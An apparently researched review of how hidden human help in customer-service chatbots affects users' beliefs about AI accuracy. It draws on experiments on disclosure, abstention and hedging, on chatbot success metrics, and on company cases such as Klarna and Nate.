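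The three experiments provide less evidence about silent handoff itself. None involved a person answering in the AI's place without users knowing, and participants made the decisions themselves, while a customer receives a finished answer. In the finance experiment, abstention was also unrelated to difficulty, so participants could not learn what the AI was bad at. A customer whose chatbot repeatedly declines to explain bills could learn that it is bad at explaining them.

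### Whether declining makes the other answers more believable

When an AI openly declines to answer some questions, users see fewer errors. If they take a refusal as a sign of care, they could also place extra trust in the answers it does give.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found no sign that refusals make people trust an AI more. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions with replies from an AI that, depending on the group, refused none, two or four of them. In every group, half of the answers the AI did give were correct. Refusals did not significantly change how accurate participants rated those answers or their overall opinion of the AI, including how trustworthy it seemed.

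This was a reasonable judgment, since the answers were no better when the AI refused more. For the same reason, the experiment did not test the effect of declining selectively. A real AI that declined the questions it was likely to get wrong would show users fewer false answers, and users who noticed would have reason to think better of it.

Users have trouble noticing when an AI declines to answer, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 people decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the right label for the 20 clear phrases. For the ten ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, another the wrong label and a third no label. People labelled 76 percent of the ambiguous phrases correctly with right suggestions, 69 percent with none and 42 percent with wrong ones. Yet on a seven-point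 scale, the groups rated the software's trustworthiness similarly, at 5.78 with right suggestions, 5.88 with wrong ones and 5.72 with none.

Participants thus trusted software that was wrong on a third of the phrases as much as software that was always right. Groups of about 36 people are too small to rule out modest differences, but the result suggests that removing errors users cannot recognise does little for trust. If so, silent handoff would also add less to trust than the arithmetic implies, at least on questions where customers never find out whether the answer was right.

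People who use an abstaining AI for their own work may draw stronger conclusions. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy and development research that gives reasons when it declines. Most users welcomed this, and some saw it as protection against invented facts. One said, "If it doesn't know, it will not provide you data." That belief is safe only if the assistant recognises nearly all the questions it would get wrong. Others found that the refusals slowed their work, and one threatened to switch to Google.

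Refusals were also unpopular in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were still about 1.5 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals on a five-point scale. When the AI refused only two questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the gain was small and not significant. The phone company's chatbot would have to decline 30 questions in 100, a higher rate than either in the experiment, so explaining its refusals might do little to placate customers.

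A company that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction therefore has a reason to keep it from openly declining to answer. It can instead let the chatbot guess, or have employees answer with or without telling users.

### Language models that hedge

A language model can also answer while admitting doubt. According to Nahar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance helps only if the model hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

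*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked. They hedged on 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time. A user who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted about three-quarters of the models' errors. Hedging is therefore a poor way to screen out wrong answers, and users may also take the absence of a hedge as assurance.

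Models may have better information about their own errors than their wording conveys. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested several possible predictors of when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would decline a question if allowed to. The model's calibrated confidence predicted refusals far better than question difficulty did. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77 percent. Under Chow's rule, that corresponds to treating a refusal as a little less than a quarter as bad as an error. For users, a refusal from such a model is a sign that the model is unsure, not that people would find the question hard.

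General warnings cannot show users which answers deserve less trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health questions in which 384 people received some form of structured information about the risks of language models and 116 did not. The information lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions about when to rely on a model. Lower trust is better calibrated only if the original trust was too high.

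More detailed signals can make users rely on the AI more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer made people less likely to follow links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the AI's own account of where it might be wrong. Users who rely on these markings instead of checking will miss errors that the AI does not flag.

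In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped suspending judgment, and they became more confident and less accurate. Paying them for correct answers only partly reversed this. An AI that sometimes openly declines to answer, instead of silently handing the question to a human, might remind people that they can decline too, though the experiment did not test this.

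## Experiments on hidden and disclosed human help

The closest field test of silent handoff is the experiment Gnewuch and colleagues ran with the telecommunications chatbot Lisa. They varied whether customers knew that employees were helping, and found that this knowledge changed how customers wrote and how much work the employees had. They did not measure how reliable customers thought the chatbot was, so evidence on that has to come from less similar experiments.

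### The field test with Lisa

For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers who opened the company's chat to one of four versions. In all four, employees stepped in whenever Lisa's score fell below the 0.95 threshold, which happened in 60.8 percent of chats.

About half of the customers read in the welcome message that if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". Separately, about half were due to see the notice "I will pass it on to my human colleague" whenever an employee took over. The others instead read "Currently looking for an answer to your question". This made four groups: one with neither notice, one with only the welcome notice, one with only the takeover notice, and one with both.

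The group that received neither notice experienced silent handoff. The holding message gave them a reason for the delay that was plausible for a chatbot. The wording of the replies also gave few signs that a person was answering, because employees had the same stock responses as the chatbot.

To check that people understood the notices, the researchers showed each of 120 other people one of four versions of a video of a chat about an unexpectedly high phone bill. The viewers rated their agreement that a human had been involved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table lists their ratings after the results from the real chats.

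| | Neither notice | Welcome notice | Takeover notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,179 | 2,326 | 2,110 | 2,351 |
| Words per customer message | 7.12 | 8.75 | 7.21 | 8.90 |
| Employee replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Employees' response time per chat (minutes) | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Video viewers' belief that a human was involved (1 to 7) | 1.46 | 3.76 | 6.17 | 6.06 |

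Without a notice, viewers were nearly certain that no human had taken part. The welcome notice left them divided, and the takeover notice convinced most of them that a human had taken part.

The viewers weren't customers, but the real customers' behaviour also suggests that most of them hadn't assumed employees were reading their messages. Customers who were told this in the welcome notice wrote longer messages in more natural sentences, and the notice would have changed little if most had already assumed it. Function words such as "the", "my" and "and" made up about 40 percent of their words, compared with 35 percent in the group with neither notice.

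These figures also suggest a rough limit of 16 percentage points on how much the employees could have improved Lisa's apparent reliability. In the group with neither notice, employees sent 0.74 replies per chat. Customers in all four groups sent an average of 4.71 messages per chat, so employees answered roughly one message in six and could not have improved the answers to the rest. The actual improvement may have been much smaller, because an employee could approve Lisa's own suggestion. Gnewuch and colleagues recorded whether employees approved, edited or replaced each suggestion, but used these records only to measure workload. The records could also be used to estimate roughly how often Lisa would have been right on the messages it handed off.

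### What the notices cost the company

Learning-to-defer research suggests that a company can announce handoffs without losing accuracy, as long as customers don't change their behavior in response. Lisa's customers did change their behavior, but when the researchers read each chat and scored how fully it resolved the customer's problem, they found no significant difference between the groups.

The notices increased employees' workload. Employee replies per chat rose by 39 percent with the welcome notice, 38 percent with the takeover notice and 70 percent with both. In an exploratory estimate, Gnewuch and colleagues put the rise in the cost of human involvement at the same 38 to 70 percent. That estimate covers only the human part of the service's costs and excludes any hiring and training. Together, the two notices added about half an employee reply and 25 seconds of response time to the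 average chat.

Customers who read the welcome notice also wrote slightly more negative messages (p = 0.018), which suggests they were slightly less happy. The company had no satisfaction ratings for these chats, so the researchers used software to score the emotional tone of the messages. Customers may have felt freer to complain once they knew a person might read the message, or the chatbot may have annoyed them more when they knew that people were available. They also asked for an employee more often, although only 3.3 percent of all chats contained such a request.

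*Teleoperated Robot Acting Autonomous for Better Customer Satisfaction* (2020) reports a similar result from a field trial in which operators remotely controlled service robots that appeared to act on their own. Customers who did not realise this rated the service higher than those who did. This evidence is weaker because the trial did not assign customers to these groups. A clumsy or slow response could both reveal the operator and lower the rating.

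These results give a company a financial reason to keep handoffs silent, and perhaps a small reason to expect customers to be more satisfied. They don't show that customers are better off not knowing about them, since their problems were solved equally well whether or not they knew.

### Why customers wrote differently

Gnewuch and colleagues explain the longer messages through impression management, people's concern with how they appear to others. A customer who thinks only software will read a message can type "wrong bill" without seeming rude. If an employee may read it, the customer is more likely to write a greeting and a full sentence. Longer messages were harder for Lisa's software to match to a customer intention, so more of them fell below the threshold and went to employees.

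The researchers tested this account with 288 people who believed they were trying out a company's new customer-service platform. Each person had to find out why a phone bill was so high. No employees took part this time, and a chatbot gave everyone scripted answers. After the takeover notice, it paused for 50 seconds, the average time employees had taken to reply in the field test.

| | Neither notice | Welcome notice | Takeover notice | Both |
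|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 7.11 | 9.02 | 10.61 | 12.26 |
| Concern about making a good impression (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.54 |
| Belief that a human was involved (1 to 7) | 2.01 | 3.50 | 5.36 | 5.23 |

Both notices increased people's concern about the impression they made, and people with more of this concern wrote in a more human-oriented style. After the researchers accounted for this concern, only the takeover notice still had a significant effect on style. Concern about impressions is a plausible explanation, but participants reported it only after the chat, so having written a careful message could have made them remember caring more about how it looked.

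A further experiment with 410 people also tested whether the notices changed people's writing style by making the chatbot seem less capable. Both notices had mentioned that the chatbot might not know the answer, so the researchers replaced this with neutral wording such as "If the situation requires". People wrote in much the same way with either wording, so mentioning the chatbot's limits did not cause the change in style.

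Impression management explains the welcome notice's effect on workload better than the takeover notice's. In the field test, the takeover notice alone lengthened messages by only about a tenth of a word, yet employee replies rose by 38 percent. After adjusting for differences between chats, the researchers found that this notice had a significant effect on writing style, but it was less than half as large as the welcome notice's. Their main statistical model connects the notices to workload only through writing style, so it can't reveal other causes. Perhaps customers who knew an employee had joined asked follow-up questions they wouldn't have asked a chatbot.

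The bill experiment also shows that people readily believe these notices. The takeover notice raised the average belief in human involvement from 2.01 to 5.36, although nobody was helping the chatbot. A company that falsely announced human help could therefore lead customers to credit employees for answers the AI wrote, which is the opposite of the error that silent handoff causes.

### What the Lisa experiments leave open about trust

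Neither the field test nor the follow-ups show whether concealment makes people overrate an AI. The field test had no customer survey, and the 120 video viewers rated whether a human had been involved, not how often the chatbot would be right without one. A viewer could be certain that no human took part and still think the chatbot was poor.

In the bill experiment, the researchers measured how competent the agent seemed only to test an alternative explanation for the change in writing style, which the results did not support. The experiment could not have tested for overtrust because the chatbot wrote every answer, so people who read no notice and gave it full credit were correct.

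Answering an open question at the end, most participants wrote that they would want a company to tell them about human involvement. Some expected to feel fooled, and to lose trust in the company, if they later discovered that it had deliberately hidden this. These are predictions about their own reactions, and they concern trust in the company. That trust could fall after such a discovery even if the customer had judged the AI's accuracy correctly.

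### Whether the workload effect would survive a better chatbot

Lisa used 2019 technology, which had trouble with the longer, full-sentence messages that the notices encouraged. A language model handles such messages well, and the extra detail may help it to answer. If the rise in workload came mostly from failed matches, it should be much smaller with a current chatbot. Gnewuch and colleagues expected the rise to fade as the technology improved.

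Other parts of the effect depend on the customers and could persist. People who know that employees are available can still ask for one, however capable the chatbot is. The increase in replies after the takeover notice is also hard to attribute to long messages, so better language processing might not remove that increase. But customers who are used to language models may already write to chatbots in full sentences, so a notice might change their writing less.

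Language models could also change what the employees do. These models sometimes give wrong answers that sound right, so Gnewuch and colleagues suggest studying when employees should check a reply before it goes out. If employees checked a fixed share of replies, their workload would be much the same whether or not the company told customers about the checks.

The 38 to 70 percent estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much disclosure would burden a company today. It applies to a chatbot that matches messages to prepared replies, and even there, Gnewuch and colleagues suggested that the company could reduce the burden by limiting message length or telling customers that its employees don't mind if people write to them as they would to a robot. Only a new field test could show how much of the effect remains when the chatbot uses a language model.

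### Whether people notice a hidden human

Silent handoff can distort trust in the AI only if users fail to notice the human help. In chat, most people seem not to notice it, even when a human writes every word.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, hired five customer-support professionals to pose as a travel chatbot. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person operates what looks like a machine. Participants planned a trip from Montreal by choosing flights and a hotel with the supposed bot's help, then explained how they thought the system worked. Thirteen suspected a human, mostly because of typing errors and slow replies. The paper reports this as 10.4 percent, but 13 of the 153 people it appears to count would be 8.5 percent. Others confidently described software that searched a database or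 had trained on common questions.

A customer has fewer chances to notice such slips when an employee answers only one message in six. The employee can also send a stock reply without typing, as Lisa's colleagues could. Silent handoff may therefore be harder to detect than a human running the whole conversation.

People do no better when they know to look for a human. For *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) told 34 people that either an AI or a human operator would control a robot. The robot used the same synthetic voice in both cases, and the researchers delayed the AI's replies to imitate human typing. Participants spoke with the robot and gave it a package, then judged who was in control. They were right in 52.2 percent of 136 interactions, which is no better than chance.

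Humans and AIs each controlled half of the interactions. Participants mistook a human for an AI in 50 of 68 cases, but an AI for a human in only 15 of 68. They answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whoever was in control. When a human was in control, more confident guesses tended to be less accurate. The sample is small, and each person contributed four judgments, but the results suggest that people guessed based more on what they expected of a robot than on what the operator did.

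The same expectation is strong in chat windows. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which one group chatted with an AI without seeing any label. Afterwards, 98 percent of that group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent remembered an AI label that had not been there. Because they had in fact talked to a chatbot, the result does not measure their ability to detect a person. But it does suggest that users now assume a chat partner is an AI unless something indicates otherwise. If so, they will normally count an employee's reply as part of the AI's record.

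Whether people detect hidden human help depends on the clues available. In a robot study, *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), people in early trials worked out that a researcher was controlling the robot, partly from the sound of keys and mouse clicks. The researchers then switched to a silent remote control kept in a pocket, and nobody suspected it. A company has more control over such clues than its customers do, since it can delay the AI's replies or give employees text to paste.

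### Whether human work improves opinions of the AI

The travel-chatbot study also gives some evidence that people credit an AI with hidden human work. Before chatting, some of Khadpe and colleagues' participants read that the bot was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others read that it was modelled after a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. The people who typed the bot's answers did not know which description each participant had read.

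Participants rated how usable they expected the AI to be before the chat and how usable they found it afterward, on a five-point scale that included whether it met their requirements. The average rose from 2.41 to 4.02 among those who had read a modest description of the AI, and from 3.10 to 3.58 among those who had read an ambitious one. A human did all the work in these chats, so the human's service improved participants' opinion of the AI.

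The size of the improvement depended heavily on the description. People who expected little were also more willing to use the system again (4.25 compared with 3.42). If this applies to customer service, silent human help would impress customers most when a company describes its chatbot modestly.

These ratings measure usability, not accuracy, and the study had no group that knew about the human operators. Some of the increase might have occurred if a good AI had replaced the operators. The researchers told participants the truth only after collecting the final ratings, so the study cannot show how far people would have revised their opinion of the AI. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) warns that hidden operators can give participants false expectations of later robots, and that participants may lose trust when those robots fall short. This concern is reasonable,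 but it is based on argument rather than a measured loss of trust.

### A mixed group of people and bots

When people and AIs act side by side without labels, observers may not learn that one performs better than the other. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 675 people in two preregistered studies, reported in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*.

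Participants played an investment game over several rounds. In each round, a player called the selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received three times as much, 30 points, and returned some. Before deciding, the selector could ask both candidates a question and read their replies. Afterwards, the selector estimated how much each candidate would return and then learned the real amounts.

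In the first study, some groups contained only people. In others, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and nobody told the players. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. They also wrote messages more than twice as long, so an attentive selector could have learned to recognise the better partners.

Selectors did not learn this. They expected only 13.7 points from the bots and chose bots and people about equally often. Their estimates for people were accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people who returned 9.7. In the groups without bots, estimates stayed close to actual returns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited people with the bots' high returns. This mistake probably explains only part of the final gap between expected and actual returns, because selectors'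 estimates for people rose by about 2 points over the game while people's actual returns fell by about 3.

Unlike in the first study, everyone in the second knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw icons showing which ones were. Without icons, selectors still underestimated the bots by 4.6 points and overestimated people by 1.7. With icons, they at first avoided the bots, choosing people 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds, but they chose people only 42 percent of the time in the last five. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots, about 1.8 too few. The icons did not significantly reduce their overestimation of people.

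The roles are reversed in customer service, where employees do better than the AI on the questions they receive. A customer who likewise fails to separate the two sources would overrate the AI.

In the second study, knowing that some candidates might be bots left most of the error in place, while icons labeling individual candidates corrected much of it over several rounds. The general knowledge is similar to a welcome notice about human help, and the icons are similar to a label on each answer. This suggests that a welcome notice alone would do little to stop customers from overrating an AI.

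The comparison has limits. The selectors judged generosity, and they learned after every round how each candidate had behaved. Customers often get no such feedback, so labels are less useful to them than they were to the selectors. The selectors also faced separate candidates, while a customer who isn't told about a handoff sees a single chatbot and has even less reason to look for two sources, which makes silent handoff harder to detect.

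### Revealing human control of robots

The closest thing to a test of how hiding human help affects beliefs about an AI's ability comes from robotics. Companies often present their work in short videos, where a robot may appear to act by itself while a person controls it remotely. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, ran a preregistered experiment on these videos with 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States.

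Each person watched 12 videos. For the treatment group, each video had a caption that said whether the footage was real or computer-generated, or whether a person was controlling the robot, and pointed out clues. The control group saw the same videos without captions. Both groups judged what the robot could do and whether it could do the task only in a laboratory or also in real-world conditions. At the end, everyone watched three videos without captions.

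| | Without captions | Change with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a person controlled the robot | 52.4% | +2.9 points |
| Overestimated where the robot could work | 43.5% | −1.6 points |
| Overestimated which tasks it could do | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

Disclosure therefore reduced overestimation only slightly. The two groups' estimates of the robots' abilities no longer differed significantly for the final videos without captions. Learning that some robots had human operators did not make people more cautious when judging the next video.

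The effects may have been small mainly because many people didn't absorb the captions. A caption gave the correct answer about human control, yet accuracy on that question rose by only 2.9 points. Most people who would otherwise have been wrong must have missed, disbelieved or forgotten it. Lisa's takeover notice, by contrast, moved viewers from near-certainty that no human was involved to a strong belief that one was. A notice that people absorb as well as they did Lisa's could have a larger effect on their beliefs about the AI.

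The experiment also can't isolate the effect of revealing a human operator. Some captions were about computer-generated images, and the results on ability combine remote-controlled robots with autonomous ones. The captions for autonomous robots explained that the robot perceived its surroundings and made its own decisions, which could raise a viewer's opinion of it.

People also do not always assume that a machine is acting alone. Without captions, they correctly identified 64.7 percent of the robot videos with remote control but only 44.6 percent of those without it, so they suspected a human operator more often than not. In the experiment by Hriscu and colleagues, people tended not to suspect human help. Hidden help may therefore inflate beliefs less where people already suspect it, as they seem to when watching a video of an impressive robot but not when using an ordinary customer-service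 chat.

### The missing direct test

No experiment appears to have compared how accurate users think an AI is after silent and announced handoffs in a chat. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison. Lisa's customers experienced both kinds of handoff, but nobody asked them how accurate the chatbot was. The travel planners all rated an AI without knowing that people had done its work. The investment game tested labels on separate partners, and the robot experiment tested captions on videos.

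Together, these experiments make it likely that silent handoff leads many users to overrate the AI. Users rarely notice hidden human help, tend to assume that a chat partner is an AI, and think better of the supposed AI after a person gives good answers. But the experiments don't measure how much users overrate it, and the error could be small when employees answer few questions or customers pay little attention to who is answering.

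In a direct test, a lower estimate of the AI's accuracy in the announced group would not be enough to show better calibration, because the estimate could be too low. Announcing a handoff keeps users from crediting the AI with an employee's answer, but they still don't see how well the AI would have answered. In the phone example, a customer who knows that employees explained the bills hasn't seen the AI try to explain one, and might guess that it would get 20 percent right when the true figure is 50 percent.

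The test should try a welcome notice and a label on each answer separately, as the Lisa experiment did. If the notice worked as well as the labels, a company could correct customers' beliefs without marking every handoff. The investment game suggests that the notice would not work as well, but its players had to tell several partners apart, which may be harder than remembering that one chatbot has human help.

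Asking participants about the AI could change the result. A customer who has thought only about "the chat" may not form an opinion of the AI until a researcher asks for one, or may start to wonder whether people were involved. Researchers could avoid this by observing what participants do instead. After a series of chats with human help, they could tell everyone that the AI will now work without employees, and let participants pay a small amount to have an answer checked. If people who had experienced silent handoff bought fewer checks on hard questions and accepted more wrong answers, the experiment would show harm as well as a mistaken belief.

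## Hybrid services in operation and cases of concealed human work

Company records show how often people answer in place of an AI, but not what customers believe about it. In ordinary customer service, people routinely answer for the AI, and companies often tell customers when this happens. The known cases of concealment come from a few start-ups and subcontractors.

### Which questions go to people

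*Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (Astvansh, 2025) analysed all 545,987 chats that an American shoe retailer logged between September 2020 and August 2021. Removing empty records and tests left 478,781 chats.

| Who served the customer | Chats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 341,879 | 71.4% |
| Chatbot, then an employee | 96,833 | 20.2% |
| Employee only | 40,069 | 8.4% |

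The retailer launched its chatbot three months into this period, so some of the employee-only chats predate it. Of the chats that began with the bot, 22 percent moved to an employee. Astvansh also checked the websites of the 25 largest American retailers and found that 16 offered chat and 14 had a bot as the first line of support.

The shoe retailer's bot announced its handoffs. In a sample transcript, it tells a customer that it will connect them with "another customer agent", and an employee using the name Kasey then greets the customer. The customer can see who solved the problem, though the word "another" might lead them to think that the bot was an employee too.

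In chats that moved from the bot to an employee, the bot wrote 61 percent of the messages and employees wrote only 10 percent. These shares greatly overstate the bot's contribution. In the sample transcript, the bot asked for an order number twice and failed to recognise it both times. An employee, Kasey, then found that an error had blocked the order and arranged for a colleague to put it through.

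Astvansh used software to sort the messages by topic. Customers and employees both wrote about shipping and payment, but the bot's messages covered neither and dealt mainly with orders, coupons and products. He concludes that customers prefer a person when they want detailed information or need to discuss something sensitive. The bot's limits could also explain the difference in topics. Its opening menu offered order status, store pickup, gift cards, the loyalty programme, unsubscribing from emails, and "other questions". Customers with a payment problem may have reached an employee because the bot could not answer them, whether or not they preferred a person.

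Payment was one of the subjects that Taobao's AI handled best. In Wang and colleagues' August 2024 experiment, people took over in 65 percent of the 11,069 AI-handled chats analysed. The breakdown by subject implies that the AI finished about 46 percent of payment chats without help, compared with 25 percent of chats about promotions and 8 percent of chats about after-sales problems. A shopper who had learned from the shoe retailer that bots can't deal with payments would have been wrong about Taobao's. Which questions go to people depends heavily on what a company has built its software to do, so experience with one company's chatbot is a poor guide to another's.

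The AI's share of the work on Taobao was also smaller than these percentages suggest. Alibaba classed only 5.8 percent of all chats in the experiment as suitable for the AI, and people handled the rest from the start. If the same share applied to the employees who supervised the AI, the AI finished only about 2 percent of their chats by itself. Both services used technology that is now old, and a current model could probably finish many more of these chats.

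The amount of work people do depends on how much of each conversation they handle, as well as on the number of handoffs. In Taobao chats transferred because the AI could not handle the problem, employees handled 65 percent of the exchanges on average. In chats transferred because the customer was frustrated, the handoff came later and employees handled 43 percent. Li, Cai and Liu (2025), in *Helper or Troublemaker?*, studied a large airline that added an AI to its phone service. Complaints became less likely, but calls did not become significantly shorter. After dealing with the AI, customers raised more new topics with employees, which could use up the time the AI had saved.

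### How success rates treat transfers and abandoned chats

Companies summarise a chatbot's performance with three main rates. There is no common standard, but they usually mean roughly the following:

- The deflection rate is the share of all customer contacts that never reach an employee.
- The containment rate is the share of chats begun with the chatbot that end without a transfer to an employee.
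- The resolution rate is the share of chats in which the chatbot solved the customer's problem.

A company can count transfers exactly, but it can't directly observe whether it solved a problem, so it has to use a substitute, such as asking customers or checking whether they come back. Alibaba records a "retrial" when a customer contacts the platform again about the same issue within seven days, and researchers treat a low retrial rate as a sign that problems get solved. In the Taobao experiment, 43 percent of all chats led to a retrial.

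The rates differ in how they treat customers who give up and customers who reach a person.

| Rate | Customer gives up and leaves | Chat moves to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Success | Failure |
| Containment | Success | Failure |
| Resolution, if the customer has to confirm it | Failure | Usually not a success for the chatbot |
| Resolution, if the customer has to stay away for seven days | Success, unless the customer returns | Depends on whether the company credits the chatbot or the service |

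A customer who accepts a wrong answer also counts as a success under all four, at least until they discover the error. Another problem with the seven-day test is that a customer may return for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a refund that takes longer than a week to arrive.

One of Astvansh's sample transcripts shows how a chat can count as contained even when the customer gets no help. A customer without an order number asks about an order. The bot promises to connect them with someone who can help, but the transfer fails and the bot says no employees are available. The chat is still grouped with those that involved only the chatbot. That group makes up 78 percent of all chats that began with the bot, so the 78 percent containment rate includes this customer and an unknown number of others like them.

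### How a rate can rise while the AI stays the same

Suppose 1,250 customers contact the phone company in a month. Of these, 250 call an employee and 1,000 open the chat. The chatbot solves 600 problems and transfers 300 chats to employees, who solve 270. The other 100 customers leave the chat without a solution, and 40 of them return within a week.

The company then tries one of two changes, neither of which alters the AI. It either hides the button for requesting an employee, so that 100 customers who would have been transferred give up, or sends 200 of the difficult chats straight to employees before the chatbot replies. In both cases, employees still solve 90 percent of the chats they receive, and 40 percent of the customers who give up return within a week.

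| | Before | Button hidden | Difficult chats go straight to employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the chatbot starts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Deflection rate | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Resolution rate, using the seven-day test | 66% | 72% | 82.5% |
| Resolution rate, if the company knew the truth | 60% | 60% | 75% |
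| Chat customers who get a solution | 87% | 78% | 87% |

Hiding the button improves all three of the rates that the company can calculate, although 90 more customers leave without a solution. Sending difficult chats straight to employees raises the containment rate even further, while customers get as many solutions as before. Even the true resolution rate rises, from 60 to 75 percent, because the company has removed difficult chats from the total. A benchmark score rises in the same way when it counts only the questions the model attempted.

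The Taobao figures also depend on which chats are counted. The AI finished 35 percent of the chats it started but only about 2 percent of all chats, and a company could accurately publish either figure.

Silent handoff can also inflate containment rates. Employees helped in most of the chats with Lisa, the telecommunications chatbot, without the customer leaving the chat window. A company that counts only formal transfers to another person or queue could record all of those chats as contained. Readers can therefore use a containment rate to judge the AI only if the company also states how it counts replies that employees write, edit or approve.

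### Whether contained chats go better

Wang and colleagues' results do not support the assumption behind maximising containment, which is that a chat is better when the AI finishes it. The researchers compared each AI-handled chat with one that an employee handled from the start, matching them on subject, the customer's history, the tone of the first message and the employee's past record.

| How the AI's chat continued | Share of AI-handled chats | Difference in retrials (percentage points) | Difference in rating (1 to 5) |
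|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it | 35.0% | −0.6 | −0.86 |
| An employee took over because the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| An employee stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| An employee took over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +6.0 | −0.93 |

The differences of less than 1 point in retrials and −0.01 in ratings are not statistically significant, and the −3.2 is only marginally significant. Customers whose chats the AI finished came back about as often as customers who had dealt with a person, but they gave much lower ratings. Their chats also took about half as long as the human ones. The paper gives a reduction of 64.6 percent, but that is a difference in logarithms. Handoffs for problems beyond the AI did as well as fully human service on both retrials and ratings, although each would count as a failure in the containment rate.

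The last row probably makes handoff after frustration look worse than it is. The researchers matched chats by how they began but grouped the AI's chats by how they developed, so they compared chats in which the customer became frustrated with chats that started similarly but may have gone smoothly. Employees did also put in less effort after these handoffs, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was beyond the AI. The same bias should favour the chats that the AI finished, since nothing went wrong badly enough for anyone to intervene, which makes their low ratings more convincing.

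Wang and colleagues think the low ratings reflect how the AI communicated rather than how well it solved problems. If so, customers were less satisfied with the AI than its results warranted. The ratings don't show that customers underestimated its accuracy, because they also reflect tone and patience, and customers rated only 17 percent of all chats in the experiment. But they are a reason not to assume that a hybrid service always makes its AI look good.

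### Klarna's figures

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved much of its customer service to an AI assistant. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. This implies that roughly 1.15 million chats went elsewhere, presumably to employees. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

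Neither figure measures how often the assistant is right. "Handled" could mean anything from the assistant solving the problem to the customer giving up. The number of equivalent agents measures workload, so it grows with the number of customers. If Klarna's chats increased by half and the assistant kept taking the same share, that number would also rise by half, even if the answers were no better.

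Klarna also reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen by 49 percent since the end of 2022, while its revenue had grown by 104 percent. It credits AI with much of this productivity gain. But headcount covers every department, and a company can cut customer service staff even if its AI doesn't answer well, at least for a while.

Accounts of what happened next differ. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, reports that Klarna replaced most of its customer-service staff, found that the AI struggled with complex problems, then scaled it back and brought people in again. Sacra reports that the staff's role changed, with AI answering easy questions and humans serving VIP customers. The figure of 850 agents fits Sacra's account better, since a company scaling back its AI would be unlikely to report that the AI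 did so much work. In both accounts, Klarna's service still depends partly on people.

Mukherjee (2026), in *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*, reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski expects a growing share of Klarna's staff to support customers. This need not mean more support employees, because after a 49 percent cut in headcount, the share would have to nearly double to keep their number at its 2022 level. Klarna has also tested recruiting its own customers as support workers who log in when demand is high, and these workers might not appear in its headcount.

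Klarna has a reason to announce human help because it treats access to a person as a benefit for its best customers. A company that sells its product as AI has the opposite incentive, since customers who see employees doing the work are less likely to believe that the product is AI.

### Companies that presented human work as AI

The shopping app Nate charged customers $1 to fill in their contact and payment details on retailers' websites, and told them that AI did the work. Citing two people who knew the company's practices, The Information reported in 2022 that workers in the Philippines had typed in the details for a significant portion of the previous year's purchases. A third person, who knew about Nate's fundraising talks, said the company had not told at least some potential investors about the manual work.

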